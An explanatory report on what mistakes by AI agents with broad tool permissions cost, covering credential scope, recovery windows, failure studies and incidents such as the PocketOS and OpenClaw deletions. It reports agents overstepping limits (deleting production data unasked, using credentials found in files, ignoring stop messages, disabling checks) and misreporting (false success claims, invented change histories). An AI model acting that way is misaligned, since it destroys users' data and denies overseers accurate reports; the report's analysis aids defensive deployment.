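# What a single mistake by an AI agent with broad tool permissions can cost in money, legal exposure and security, and what limits the damage

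## What an agent can do with its tools, and how one action becomes a loss

An AI agent is a large language model that runs in a loop, choosing actions and carrying them out with software tools. Besides returning text as a chatbot does, it can edit files, change database records, send email and order payments, often without a person checking each step. Programmers took up agents first. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how customers use its Claude models, reports that software engineering accounts for nearly half of the actions agents took through the company's public interface. Customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each account for a few percentage points at most.

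*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) calls a chatbot's failure informational and an agent's failure operational. A reader who notices a chatbot's false answer can discard it, and nothing outside the conversation has changed. If an agent deletes a record or makes a payment by mistake, the change remains whatever the model writes next. How much money such a failure costs, which legal duties it triggers and what it exposes to intruders depend largely on the deployer, the person or organisation that puts the agent to use and gives it its permissions.

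### From a request to a tool call

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans how to make progress, acts with the tools it has, observes the outcome and starts again. The report uses "plan" to describe a pattern in the output, without claiming that the software understands or intends anything. The model only produces text. A surrounding program, the harness, turns that text into actions and the results back into text for the model. The harness can also include an approval step, where a person must confirm an action before it runs. Anthropic's *trustworthy agents* stresses that an agent's behaviour depends on the harness, the tools and the working environment as well as on the model, so a better model alone does not make a badly configured agent safe.

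Each action is a tool call, one request to outside software such as a command, a database query or a payment order. Many agents make these calls in a common format, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in which a small program called a server offers tools to any compatible agent. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), defines a tool as having a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema that lists the inputs it expects. To call the tool, the agent's software sends the name and the input values. In the specification's example, the software calls a tool named get_weather with New York as the input and gets back a few lines of text with the temperature. A call that deletes a customer's account has the same form.

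### Where the system checks authority

Most calls that could do harm carry a credential, which is a key, token or login that a system uses to identify who is making the request. The credential's permission scope is the set of operations and resources it allows. Suppose a clerk at an online shop tells an agent that the customer who placed order 4417 has moved to 12 Mill Lane.

1. The harness gives the model the clerk's message and the list of available tools.
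2. The model produces a call to a tool named, say, update_order, with the order number and the new address as inputs.
3. The harness may show the call to the clerk and wait for a yes. The MCP specification recommends this for sensitive operations but does not require it.
4. The harness sends the call to the shop's order system together with the credential. The order system checks that the credential is valid, that its scope covers changes to orders, and that the inputs have the right form.
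5. The order system overwrites the old address and returns a confirmation, which the model passes on to the clerk.

If the model had written 4471 instead, the credential would still be valid, its scope would cover that order too, and the order number would be well-formed. The order system would change a stranger's address and report success. It never receives the clerk's message, so it can't check the order number against it. The clerk could catch the error before the change only at the approval step, and only by reading the digits.

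The protocol's security rules also mostly concern the credential. Servers must validate inputs and control access, and they must accept only tokens meant for them (Model Context Protocol, 2026). These rules are instructions to whoever builds the server. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) points out that the protocol specifies how the parts communicate but does not itself enforce any access policy. The November revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025) made authorization optional and told builders of tools that run on the user's own machine to take credentials "from the environment", which often means the keys already stored in the machine's settings. An agent on a programmer's laptop can therefore have much of the programmer's own authority.

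The scope of an agent's credential matters a great deal when a company runs both a production system, which customers use, and a staging system, a copy where programmers try changes first. A command to empty a database table looks the same in both. If the credential opens both systems, the live data are safe only as long as the agent names the right target, whereas the worst mistake with a staging-only credential might waste an afternoon.

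### Mistakes, attacks and misuse

Here, a single mistake means one wrong action, or one wrong decision that the agent carries out as a batch, in ordinary use and with no attacker. If a clerk asks the agent to cancel unpaid orders and it uses a faulty filter and cancels 3,000 paid ones, that counts as one mistake. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian take two more examples from a catalogue of failures by Microsoft's AI Red Team, which probes AI systems for weaknesses. In one, an agent asked to "get rid of" a specific record deletes an entire database table. In the other, a personnel agent dismisses an employee when the manager had only wanted advice on poor performance.

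In a prompt injection attack, an outsider plants instructions in something the agent reads, such as a support ticket or an email, and the model acts on them as if they came from its user. In deliberate misuse, the person directing the agent intends the harm. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) gives the example of cyber espionage in 2025 with general-purpose tools for running code.

In all of these cases, the agent's permissions limit the damage. As Stein notes, an agent can obey a planted instruction to send money only if it has a tool that sends money, and the same is true of sending money by accident. Attacks and mistakes are otherwise worth treating separately, because an attacker looks for the most damaging action the permissions allow. Losses from attacks therefore tend towards the maximum, while a mistake can cause a loss of any size up to it. A filter that catches hostile text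 also won't stop an agent from using the wrong order number. In a real incident it can be hard to tell an attack from a mistake, since an agent that acts on an assumption typically leaves no record of having made one.

In tests, agents often make mistakes of this sort even without an adversary. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite ToolEmu, a 2024 test with 144 cases, simulated tools and no hostile users. The safest agent failed 23.9% of the time, with failures that included financial loss and deleted data. That figure is not an error rate for ordinary work today, because the models of 2024 are long out of date and many of the test instructions omitted details that the agent needed.

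### What makes a mistake cheap or expensive

The blast radius of an action is everything it can damage, given the agent's permissions and the connections between systems. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says that potential damage scales directly with the trust and permissions a user has granted. This seems right as a rule of thumb, though the blast radius can be larger than the written permissions suggest. If a company keeps its backups on the same disk as its data, an agent with permission to delete the disk can also delete the backups.

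Timing matters as much, because a mistake can be undone only if the time to detection (how long it goes unnoticed) is shorter than the recovery window (how long the action can still be undone). A sent email has no recovery window. A soft delete has one because it hides data at once but destroys it only after a set delay. If that delay is 30 days, staff who notice the mistake on day 2 can restore the data and make good two days of disruption, but by day 31 the data is gone.

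Agents make it harder to correct a mistake in time. Reid and colleagues warn that a failure among connected agents can spread faster than a person can step in. Even a single agent builds later steps on earlier ones. By the time anyone questions the address on order 4471, it may already be on a parcel label and an invoice, and correcting the order won't bring back the parcel.

The cost of a mistake then comes to:

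*total loss = direct loss + interruption + repair + legal and third-party costs − recoveries*

Direct loss is the money or data lost, such as a refund the shop did not owe. Interruption is the business lost while a system is down, and repair is the staff time spent finding and correcting the damage. Legal and third-party costs include legal advice and compensation for customers. Recoveries are whatever comes back, for example through a bank reversal or an insurance payment.

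In an invented example, a shop's AI agent wrongly refunds €30 to each of 2,000 customers, a direct loss of €60,000. The shop loses another €8,000 in sales while its payment system is suspended, and spends €5,000 on tracing the refunds and €4,000 on fees and legal advice. Customers return €45,000, which leaves a total loss of €32,000, about half the amount refunded. A spending ceiling would have reduced the direct loss. If the shop had noticed the mistake a week later, it would probably have recovered less.

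In any such sum, data that staff restore from a backup should count either as never lost or as lost and recovered, so that the saving is counted only once. The headline figure for a loss is often nominal, meaning the stated value of what was lost. The realised loss is the value the owner could have obtained for it. The two are the same for euros in a bank account but can differ widely for an asset with few buyers.

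### How many tools can act

Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, made the widest count of what agents' tools can do, examining 177,436 public MCP tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. He searched GitHub, a code-sharing site, for projects that mention an MCP server, and added entries from Smithery, a registry of such servers, and from two published lists, which gave 73,338 candidates. He then removed duplicates and projects that no user had starred, used a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to remove entries that were not working servers, and kept only servers with clearly defined tools. This left 19,388 servers.

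The same model then sorted the tools into those that read data (perception), those that analyse it (reasoning) and those that change something outside the agent (action). People with graduate degrees in machine learning labelled samples without seeing the model's labels, and the two sets matched 81% of the time. By this classification, 36% of the tools (roughly 64,000) can change something outside the agent, and about half can only read data.

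Downloads have shifted much further towards tools that take actions. These tools made up 27% of downloads in November 2024 and 65% in February 2026. (The UK AI Security Institute's own summary, *How are AI Agents used?*, gives the starting share as 24%.) Among tools from registered companies, the share rose from 21% to 71%. Much of the growth came from tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer, and so take a very wide range of actions.

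However, downloads are only a rough measure of use. Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers to download figures, and a download records an installation, which may not lead to any tool calls. The method also counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server. On NPM, one of the two download sites, 13 servers account for 79% of downloads, so the trend may depend heavily on a few popular packages. Stein suggests that the data might mostly reflect which tools developers are trying out.

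To assess how far tools are used for high-stakes tasks, Stein matched them to occupations and used a US survey in which employees rate how much their decisions affect other people, or their employer's money and reputation. Most action tools belong to occupations in the middle of the scale, such as systems administration, but he gives no total for the high-stakes group. Finance has more action tools than its place on the scale would predict, and the number of servers that can execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. In other high-stakes occupations, the tools tend to cover the less dangerous parts of the job. Medical tools, for instance, process images but do not authorise prescriptions. The study could not include private tools, which may handle more dangerous tasks.

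The scale's larger problem for estimating losses is that it rates occupations, not actions. When an agent deleted the production database of the software company PocketOS, it was doing a systems administrator's work, which the scale rates as medium stakes. Stein lists reversibility among the things future work should measure.

Anthropic had Claude classify a sample of 998,481 tool calls from late 2025 and early 2026. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard. These figures are reassuring about the typical call, but 0.8% of the sample is still about 8,000 apparently irreversible actions. Claude saw each call and its surrounding context but little of the customer's wider systems. That seriously limits the irreversibility figure, because whether a deletion is reversible depends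 on whether the receiving system kept a copy, and the call usually looks the same either way.

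## How an agent comes to take the wrong action

A wrong tool call usually traces back to a problem several steps earlier, often a missing detail or an error message. The same few causes recur in the documented cases of 2025 and 2026, sometimes two or three in one incident.

### A guess about what a name refers to

An agent has to turn a person's loose description into the exact values a tool needs. Someone who asks it to clear out "the old files" has not specified which files, but a delete command needs a list or a pattern. The model fills in the value that is most plausible given the text in front of it. The harness passes the command on, and the computer deletes everything that matches. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how agents fail, gives the example of an agent that deletes files still in use because they match "old". Checking the files' dates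 might have prevented the error, but nothing in the loop forces the agent to do so.

Stale information can lead to the same kind of error. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a case that a user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reported on GitHub. The agent relied on project notes that were eight days old and did not check the live code. It concluded that the login system was broken and proposed deleting working code to rebuild something that already existed. Someone seems to have caught the plan in time, since the agent's later message describes what it "would have" broken.

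In another of their cases, an agent tried to work on files in the user's home folder but got the path wrong. The folder it named did not exist, so there was nothing to damage. A wrong guess is dangerous when it matches something real, as order 4471 did in the shop example.

### An instruction that drops out of the conversation

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window. When a long task fills the window, many harnesses replace the earlier part of the conversation with a summary, a step known as compaction. If the summary omits a rule that the user gave at the start, the model continues the task without that rule but with the same tools and credentials.

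Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, described a failure of this kind on X in February 2026. She had been trying out OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on her Mac mini. It managed a small test inbox well for weeks, so she came to trust it and gave it access to her real inbox. She says she told it to suggest what it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to" (posts reproduced in Willison, 2026).

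The real inbox was much larger, and by Yue's account its size triggered compaction, which made the agent lose her instruction. It began clearing out mail in bulk without showing her a plan. A comment in one of its commands, visible in her screenshot, reads "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", with an exception for mail already on a keep list. Yue, who was following on her phone, asked at 6:00 pm what was going on. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, told it to stop at 6:02 and wrote "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept issuing commands. She ran to the Mac mini and, according to HackerNoon's *Your agent doesnt need to be malicious to ruin your day*, stopped the agent by killing all the processes on the machine.

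Accounts of the damage differ. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports more than 200 deleted emails, and The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports hundreds trashed or archived. Goldman's Fortune article, *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (2026), says the agent deleted the entire inbox. The lower figures fit better with the fact that Yue interrupted the run. The commands in the screenshot also refer to the trash, from which mail can normally be restored, so she may have been able to recover much of it.

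Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake". During weeks of trials, the agent had followed the rule while it was in its context, but the test inbox was apparently too small to trigger compaction, so the trials could not show what would happen afterward. The approval step was also only a sentence in the conversation. If the harness had blocked every delete command until Yue confirmed it, losing that sentence would have done no harm. Her stop messages had a similar weakness because they were only more text for the model to process, whereas killing the processes ended the loop.

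Compaction is a plausible explanation, but it is Yue's own, and CoClaw, an unofficial site about OpenClaw, notes that the public record does not independently confirm it. Agents also break rules that are still in the conversation. Al Hasan and Biswas describe a case from September 2025 in which a developer asked an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to patch a live web service and told it, "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code". The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. Better summaries of the conversation would probably not have prevented this.

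### A repair nobody asked for

An agent keeps working until the task is done or something stops it, so it tends to treat an obstacle as one more thing to fix. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a set of test tasks for programming agents, gives a small example. A user wants a script that adds the contents of one file to another and renumbers the lines, without adding the same text again if it is run more than once. The agent's script meets the last requirement by emptying the source file after adding its text, so that a second run has nothing to add. The user loses the original of a file they never asked the agent to change.

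Agents can remove an obstacle without solving the problem behind it. In one of the GitHub cases, a user asked an agent to fix type errors, which arise when a program receives the wrong kind of data. The agent made the errors go away by disabling the code that checked the data. Halamish and Tokarev (2026) recount in *Agent-Inflicted Damage* that the PocketOS deletion also began with an obstacle, a credential problem during work on the staging system.

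Access errors are especially risky obstacles. When a system rejects a request as unauthorised, this may be the bug that the user wants fixed, or it may be a limit doing its job, and the error message can be identical. Al Hasan and Biswas describe an agent that a developer had asked to debug exactly such an error. The sequence was short:

1. The agent did not ask for a test key. It searched the developer's computer for credentials.
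2. It found secrets in a settings file, which it could read because it was running on the developer's machine.
3. It put them into a command that sent a request to the service, and the secrets ended up in the logs of an outside system.

Nobody had given the agent those credentials for this task. But a system that receives a valid key can't distinguish one the user supplied from one the agent found in a file. The agent's real permissions therefore include those of every working credential it can find, and a deployer who lists only the keys it was meant to use will underestimate the damage it could do.

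### A false report of success

The developer with the broken web service pointed out the forbidden change. The agent replied that it had reverted the file and that a comparison of the old and new versions showed no differences, but the change was still there. The agent had separately added a software library without checking that it would run on that service. The library crashed the live system and forced an emergency rollback. The developer reported losing several hours to the two problems.

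A false report delays detection of a mistake and so leaves less time to recover from it, though it does no direct damage to the system. If an agent deletes the wrong records and reports a successful clean-up, the user has no reason to check the backups until someone notices the data is missing. False reports are possible because the model writes the closing message itself. Even if the harness keeps an accurate record of each command and its result, usually nothing forces the message to match that record.

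Agents sometimes support their reports with false evidence. In another GitHub case, a user told an agent to keep the existing design of a data-collection program. The agent rewrote it, the program crashed, and the agent then made up a history of code changes to explain the crash. Users who want proof should therefore run the check themselves or read the result in the harness's log.

### What 547 complaints can show

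Al Hasan and Biswas collected these cases to study how programming agents fail in ordinary work, with no attacker involved. They gathered 16,586 issues, the public bug reports and complaints that users file on GitHub, from the pages of 13 AI models and coding tools. Three language models voted on which issues described a safety failure, leaving 789. The first author and two trained annotators read these, removed set-up errors and ordinary bugs, and confirmed 547. In trial rounds, the annotators agreed almost perfectly with the first author on how to label incidents.

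They rated 326 of the 547 as high or critical. High means severe but recoverable with a lot of manual work, and critical means immediate and irreversible harm. The most common types of failure, along with two others that bear on the causes above, were:

| Type of failure | Incidents | Share of 547 |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation: breaking an explicit instruction | 221 | 40.4% |
| Destructive operation: permanently deleting data or code without authorisation | 134 | 24.5% |
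| Authorization bypass: getting round access controls or other limits | 100 | 18.3% |
| Contextual forgetting: losing track of the state of the work or of earlier constraints | 89 | 16.3% |
| Deception: claiming an action without evidence of having done it | 86 | 15.7% |

One incident can have several labels, so the five counts add up to 630, more than the number of incidents. The researchers use the web-service case as an example of both a constraint violation and a deception. They use "deception" to describe only the output and make no claim about intent.

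Some incidents also had more than one consequence. Users reported some system degradation in 411 incidents, data loss in 170, a security breach in 101 and financial loss in 48, including one with a $2,400 cloud bill.

Over 65% of the incidents arose when agents were fixing bugs or setting up or configuring systems. Al Hasan and Biswas take this as a sign that risk grows with an agent's power to change things. That is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if programmers used agents mostly for these tasks. The severity ratings are slightly better evidence. Annotators rated 65.1% of the bug-fixing failures and 68.4% of the set-up failures as high or critical, while they rated more than half of the failures in documentation and in optimisation (making code run faster) as medium or lower. However, these ratings cover only failures that someone chose to report.

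These counts can't be turned into failure rates without the number of tasks attempted, and people don't file issues when an agent succeeds. The data can't support the paper's claim that agents "rarely fail safely", because an agent that stops and asks for help has failed safely but generates no incident to count. Public issues also miss failures that companies handle internally and those that nobody has noticed. Al Hasan and Biswas say that they cannot estimate the probability of failure for any task.

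Counts from companies that sell protection against agents need even more care. Halamish and Tokarev work for Cyera, a data-security firm with a product called Agent Guardian. They started from 7,246 public records, used Claude to sort them, reviewed the results by hand and arrived at 344 verified cases, 188 of them without an outside attacker. But their three categories add up to 218, a number they don't explain. One example is a customer database that a retailer's chatbot operation left open to the public, which may not have involved any action by an agent. For another, they write only that Claude Code "reportedly performed actions beyond the user's expected intent". Cyera's list is useful mainly because it often gives the GitHub issue number, which leads to the user's original report.

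### How often agents go wrong

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closer to a rate in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* because they started from whole work sessions, whether or not anything went wrong. They analysed logs of 20,574 sessions between developers and programming agents from September 2024 to April 2026. A language model (GPT-5.4) picked out episodes in which the developer objected to something the agent had done. A second pass removed nearly half for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118 episodes, or about 0.8 per session. Two experts checked 200 of them and judged 93% genuine.

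In 90.5% of the episodes, the harm was lost effort and trust, with no irreversible damage to a system. If all the remaining episodes had done serious damage, which the study does not claim, there would have been about seven per 100 sessions. The true figure is uncertain because the model's severity ratings matched the experts' only 64% of the time. The method also misses any damage that the developer did not notice or did not mention in the chat.

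The causes look much the same as in the GitHub study. Agents broke a constraint in 38% of episodes, which was again the most common cause. They misread the developer's intent in 27%, and in 44% of those cases the request had left out something important. They reported inaccurately on their own work in 23% of episodes and went beyond the scope of the request in 10%. Broken constraints rank first in two very different samples, so the finding is fairly solid, at least for programming. Tang and colleagues also found that the rate of episodes fell over time, while broken constraints and inaccurate reports made up a growing share of them.

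Chen and colleagues measured harm directly, on tasks with no hostile content. They took 200 programming tasks, each with an automatic test of whether the agent had completed it. A language model then reworded each task slightly, leaving out a detail or giving the agent more discretion, and wrote a second test for one particular kind of harm. If an agent attempting the reworded task passed the first test and also caused the harm, the researchers kept the task. Otherwise the model reworded it again, up to five times. This produced 1,046 tasks, from which the researchers selected the 150 that judge models rated highest.

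Four stronger agents that had played no part in building the set then attempted these 150 tasks. On average, they completed 95.1% of them, but in 58.2% of all tasks they completed the work and also caused the harm. They completed only 37.0% safely. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest rate of completing tasks while causing harm, at 50.7%, and Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest, at 72.0%. The rate for the newer Claude Opus 5 was 56.2%.

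These rates of more than half probably overstate how often agents cause harm in ordinary tasks, because the set includes only tasks on which a weaker agent had already caused harm. Human reviewers also accepted only 84% of a sample of 25 tasks as valid, so some of the recorded harm may not be real. A less selective figure comes from the construction stage, when a model reworded the tasks. On the first rewording, before that model had learned from any failed attempt, the weaker agents completed the task but caused harm 16% or 21% of the time, depending on which model did the rewording. This figure probably also overstates the everyday risk, because the model was looking for wording that would cause harm and faulty tests had not yet been removed.

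The benchmark shows that finishing a task is poor evidence of finishing it safely, and that more capable models still fall for many of the same traps. Chen and colleagues mention four other 2026 benchmarks, including OverEager-Bench and SABER, that also found that agents complete tasks more often than they complete them safely.

Nobody has published a reliable rate of harmful mistakes per tool call in everyday use. Anthropic's figure of 0.8% counts calls that appeared irreversible, whether or not they were mistakes. Even a low error rate per step would add up over a long task. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, told Goldman that a system with 95% accuracy on each step becomes chaotic over 20 steps. If the errors were independent and the agent never corrected one, it would get all 20 steps right only 36% of the time (0.95 to the power of 20). Real agents correct some of their errors,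 so this calculation is only an illustration.

### What an agent's "confession" is worth

After an accident, users often ask the agent why it acted as it did, and the answer can read like a confession. The agent that invented a history of code changes later wrote, "I tried to blame the user instead of admitting I broke it." The agent that disabled the data checks wrote that it had been "taking shortcuts". Al Hasan and Biswas quote both statements when they discuss causes, although elsewhere they rightly warn against reading intent into an agent's output.

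Such statements are weak evidence because the model normally has no record of the computation that led to the earlier command. When the user asks for an explanation, the harness sends the model the conversation so far, and the model generates a plausible reply. If the user asks why it ignored a rule, the question already contains an explanation, and the model is very likely to agree with an angry user. Syed and colleagues list this known failure of agents as post-hoc rationalisation, in which the stated reasoning does not reflect the process that produced the output. In one of the GitHub cases, an agent excused a skipped step by saying that it had relied on "visual scanning", an ability it did not have.

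Yue's agent also apologised and acknowledged that it had violated her instructions, according to Particle.news' *Meta AI Safety Director Says OpenClaw Agent Deleted Hundreds of Emails*. By then her objection was in the model's context, whatever compaction had removed earlier. The apology therefore doesn't show whether the rule was missing when the agent acted, or was there and the agent didn't follow it. A deployer needs to know which it was, because a missing rule calls for a change to the harness, while a failure to follow the rule would remain a problem even if every summary were perfect.

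An agent's account of its mistake can still be a useful lead when it includes details that people can check. Anyone can open the file and see whether the data checks are switched off, though not whether the agent was "taking shortcuts". A log of the exact text the model received just before the wrong call is better evidence of the cause, because it would show whether that text still included the rule. With that log, an engineer can rerun the step many times, with and without the suspected cause, and see whether the mistake goes away. Public complaints rarely include such records. Al Hasan and Biswas tried to separate causes in the model from causes in the surrounding software for only 15 incidents. They attributed nine to the model and six to the software, and they call this result preliminary.

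## When the action deletes data or stops a service

When an agent deletes data by mistake, the loss depends on which copies survive and how soon someone can restore them. The PocketOS deletion of 24 April 2026 is unusually well documented because both the customer and its hosting company published accounts. The two accounts agree on which command deleted the data but disagree about much of what made the deletion possible.

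### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company whose software runs the daily business of rental firms, mostly car rental: reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking. It kept its systems on Railway, a cloud host. Its founder, Jer Crane, told the story on X a little more than 30 hours after the deletion. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, it happened like this:

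1. On Friday afternoon, an agent was doing a routine job in the staging system. It was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.
2. The agent ran into a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the unit of storage in which Railway keeps a database.
3. For that it needed a credential. It found a token in a file that had nothing to do with the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token worked for every operation in Railway's API, the interface through which programs give the host orders.
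4. The agent sent a single request, volumeDelete, with the identifier of a volume. Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds.
5. The volume held the production database. Railway stored a volume's backups inside the volume, so they went too.

The newest copy that PocketOS could restore was three months old. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes, and Cooper replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data.

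By then it was Saturday, and people were arriving to collect cars from firms that had no record of them. Crane restored the three-month-old copy, which got the firms working again but without any reservations or new customers from the past three months. He spent the day helping them rebuild bookings from calendars, confirmation emails and the payment histories at Stripe, which processes card payments. Stripe was also still billing the firms that had signed up with PocketOS most recently, but the restored database had no accounts for them. Crane expected that mismatch to take weeks to fix.

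It probably took less, because Railway recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's message of Monday 27 April announcing the recovery, and describes the data as restored "apparently in full". Someone presumably still had to merge the bookings rebuilt over the weekend with the recovered ones. Crane gives no figure for the damage in his post. The remaining losses were the interruption and the repair work. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* quotes Crane saying that he was up for two days straight, and his customers did emergency work of their own. Anyone who reads only his first post will overestimate the final loss.

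Railway confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. The only source for the staging task, the token's purpose and the nine seconds is Crane. The evidence for why the agent did it is weaker still. When Crane asked it afterwards, the agent answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Futurism cautions that Crane's account relies heavily on this self-diagnosis, which is no better evidence than any other agent's "confession".

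Neither account explains how an agent working in staging got the identifier of the production volume. According to its answer, the agent had not checked whether the two environments shared a volume. If they did, PocketOS had not separated its staging data from its production data.

### What Crane and Railway dispute

Crane wrote that customers could not limit a Railway token by operation, environment or resource, so every token was "effectively root", with full access. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He says that customers could limit a token to a single environment, and that the token in this case had the widest scope Railway offered. He concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make these options obvious, and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required.

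The evidence supports Railway on environments, since a January 2026 copy of its *Public API Reference* already described project tokens that work in only one environment. Crane seems to be right about operations. One customer, bfkazmierczak, had asked in *Feature Request* for tokens that exclude destructive actions. Another, 0xsikipon, reported in *Project Token Can’t Rename Volumes* in September 2026 that even a project token can delete volumes, though it can't rename them.

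If that was also true in April, the narrower token might not have protected PocketOS's data. A token limited to staging could not have accessed the production database. But PocketOS wanted the token for managing web domains, and if those domains belonged to the live service, it would have needed a project token for production, which could also have deleted the production volume.

Nobody disputes that Railway held the data for 48 hours when a person deleted a volume through its dashboard, but deleted it at once when the request came through the API. Abdelwahab calls the agent's route a "legacy endpoint", while Railway's reference presents the public API as the same one that powers the dashboard. An answer to sungkhum on Railway's forum, in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, reconciles the two descriptions by explaining that the API had two ways to delete a volume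 and only the dashboard used the one with a grace period. On 1 May, Railway announced in *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026) that API deletions now wait 48 hours too.

Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about the backups. Crane says the agent deleted them, and his post quotes a supporting line from Railway's *Backups*, "Wiping a volume deletes all backups". Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made the backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps offsite copies for disasters, whatever the customer has set up. He doesn't say which copy the recovered data came from. The distinction made no difference to the rental firms that Saturday, because nobody at Railway could yet tell Crane that a usable copy existed.

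Crane also criticizes Railway for promoting its MCP server to users of programming agents, because he believes it relies on the same all-powerful tokens. The agent in this incident never used that server. Abdelwahab says that the server's tokens are short-lived, that users choose which projects it can access, and that it offers a fixed set of tools, "so it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". That conclusion is overstated, because an agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong target.

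### Agent, coding tool, host and customer

The agent started the chain of events by taking an irreversible step that nobody had requested, using a key that nobody had given it for that purpose. Crane stresses that he was paying for Anthropic's flagship model, so a cheap model does not explain the mistake. But agents make unrequested repairs often enough that the other parties should have planned for one.

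Cursor's share of the responsibility is the hardest to judge. Crane quotes documentation in which Cursor promises guardrails that can stop commands capable of destroying production systems, and he says that both Cursor's rules and his own project's rules failed. In the answer included in his post, the agent quotes an order never to guess, which is too general for a filter to enforce, and a ban on destructive *git* commands (git is a program for managing versions of code). A sensible reader would extend that ban to deleting a database, but the agent sent a web request, which a filter built to enforce the ban's wording would have let through. Crane doesn't say whether he had set Cursor to ask before running commands. When Tom's Hardware reported the recovery, it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

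Railway's share of the responsibility is well documented, largely because Railway has conceded it. Railway had judged a 48-hour delay necessary for deletions people made in the dashboard, but it didn't apply the delay to deletions made by programs, which act faster and check less before acting. Crane noticed the loss within ten minutes. With the delay in place, he could have undone the deletion that afternoon, and PocketOS would have lost perhaps an hour.

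PocketOS had kept a token with full permissions in a file on a work computer, and it had no recent copy of its data outside Railway's volume. When a critic said Crane was blaming everyone except his own company, Crane admitted the first problem, replying that "our mistake was having a production key on our computer". But he also asked whether a driver is at fault when the airbags he paid for turn out not to exist.

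The comparison works well for the missing undo but less well for the backups, because Railway had documented what would happen to them. Before the incident, another customer, tlonny, had asked about this danger in the forum thread *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*. He feared he would one day wipe production by accident, and another user advised him to keep an offsite backup. Railway now warns in its Postgres guide that volume backups do not protect against deleting the volume, and recommends exporting the data separately.

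Either company could have prevented or limited the loss on its own. If Railway had offered a way to undo the deletion, all the data would have been saved. If PocketOS had exported its data every night, it would have lost at most a day of bookings, even if Railway had recovered nothing. Railway is more to blame for the instant deletion, and PocketOS for the lack of a recent backup. A better-behaved agent would have prevented this accident, but a single mistyped command could still have destroyed the same data.

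### DataTalks.Club and the wrong list

Two months earlier, another agent had deleted a database and its backups, this time while the owner watched. The database belonged to DataTalks.Club, which runs courses in data engineering and related subjects. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, gives an hour-by-hour account of the night of 26 February 2026 in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, written under the name alexeyondata.

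Grigorev was using Claude Code to help move a different website to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. He used Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud resources from written instructions. Terraform records what it has built in a state file, and its destroy command removes everything listed there. Claude had advised him to keep the website separate from the course platform, but he put both in the same Terraform setup to save $5 to $10 a month.

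The state file was still on Grigorev's old computer. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing systems and began to build everything a second time. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the run and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. While the agent worked, he copied over the old Terraform folder, including the state file, and pointed the agent to it so that it could compare the two sets of resources.

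The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the new state file with the old one, which Grigorev did not notice. It then wrote that it would run the destroy command because this would be cleaner than deleting the resources individually. Grigorev thought this logical and let it run. But the state file now listed the real course platform, so at about 11 pm Terraform removed the platform's database, network and servers. AWS deleted the automatic snapshots along with the database, which held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries.

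Around midnight Grigorev upgraded his AWS support plan, which added about 10% to his bill. Within the hour, support staff found a snapshot that he could not see in his own account. An internal team had to restore it, and the database came back about 24 hours after the deletion. The table of course answers alone had 1,943,200 rows.

A short approval step would probably not have helped. Grigorev was following the work and had already caught one error. He also knew Terraform well. In an interview for Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he calls the episode embarrassing because he teaches the tool. He approved a sentence about cleaning up duplicates, and he would have needed to read the list of resources to see that it meant something else. Fortune (2026) traces the accident to the set-up mistake on the new laptop. The accident did begin there, but the missing file alone produced only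 some unwanted duplicates. The deletion also required the shared setup and an agent that could run `destroy` on the live account.

Grigorev says that the incident was his own fault and that he had relied on backups without fully testing whether he could restore them. That admission is against his interest, but his account is the only evidence for the rest of the sequence of events.

### Replit and a rollback that worked

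In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit, a platform where users build software by describing it to an agent. Fortune reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, although Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes. The freeze was an instruction to the agent and did not change its access to the live database.

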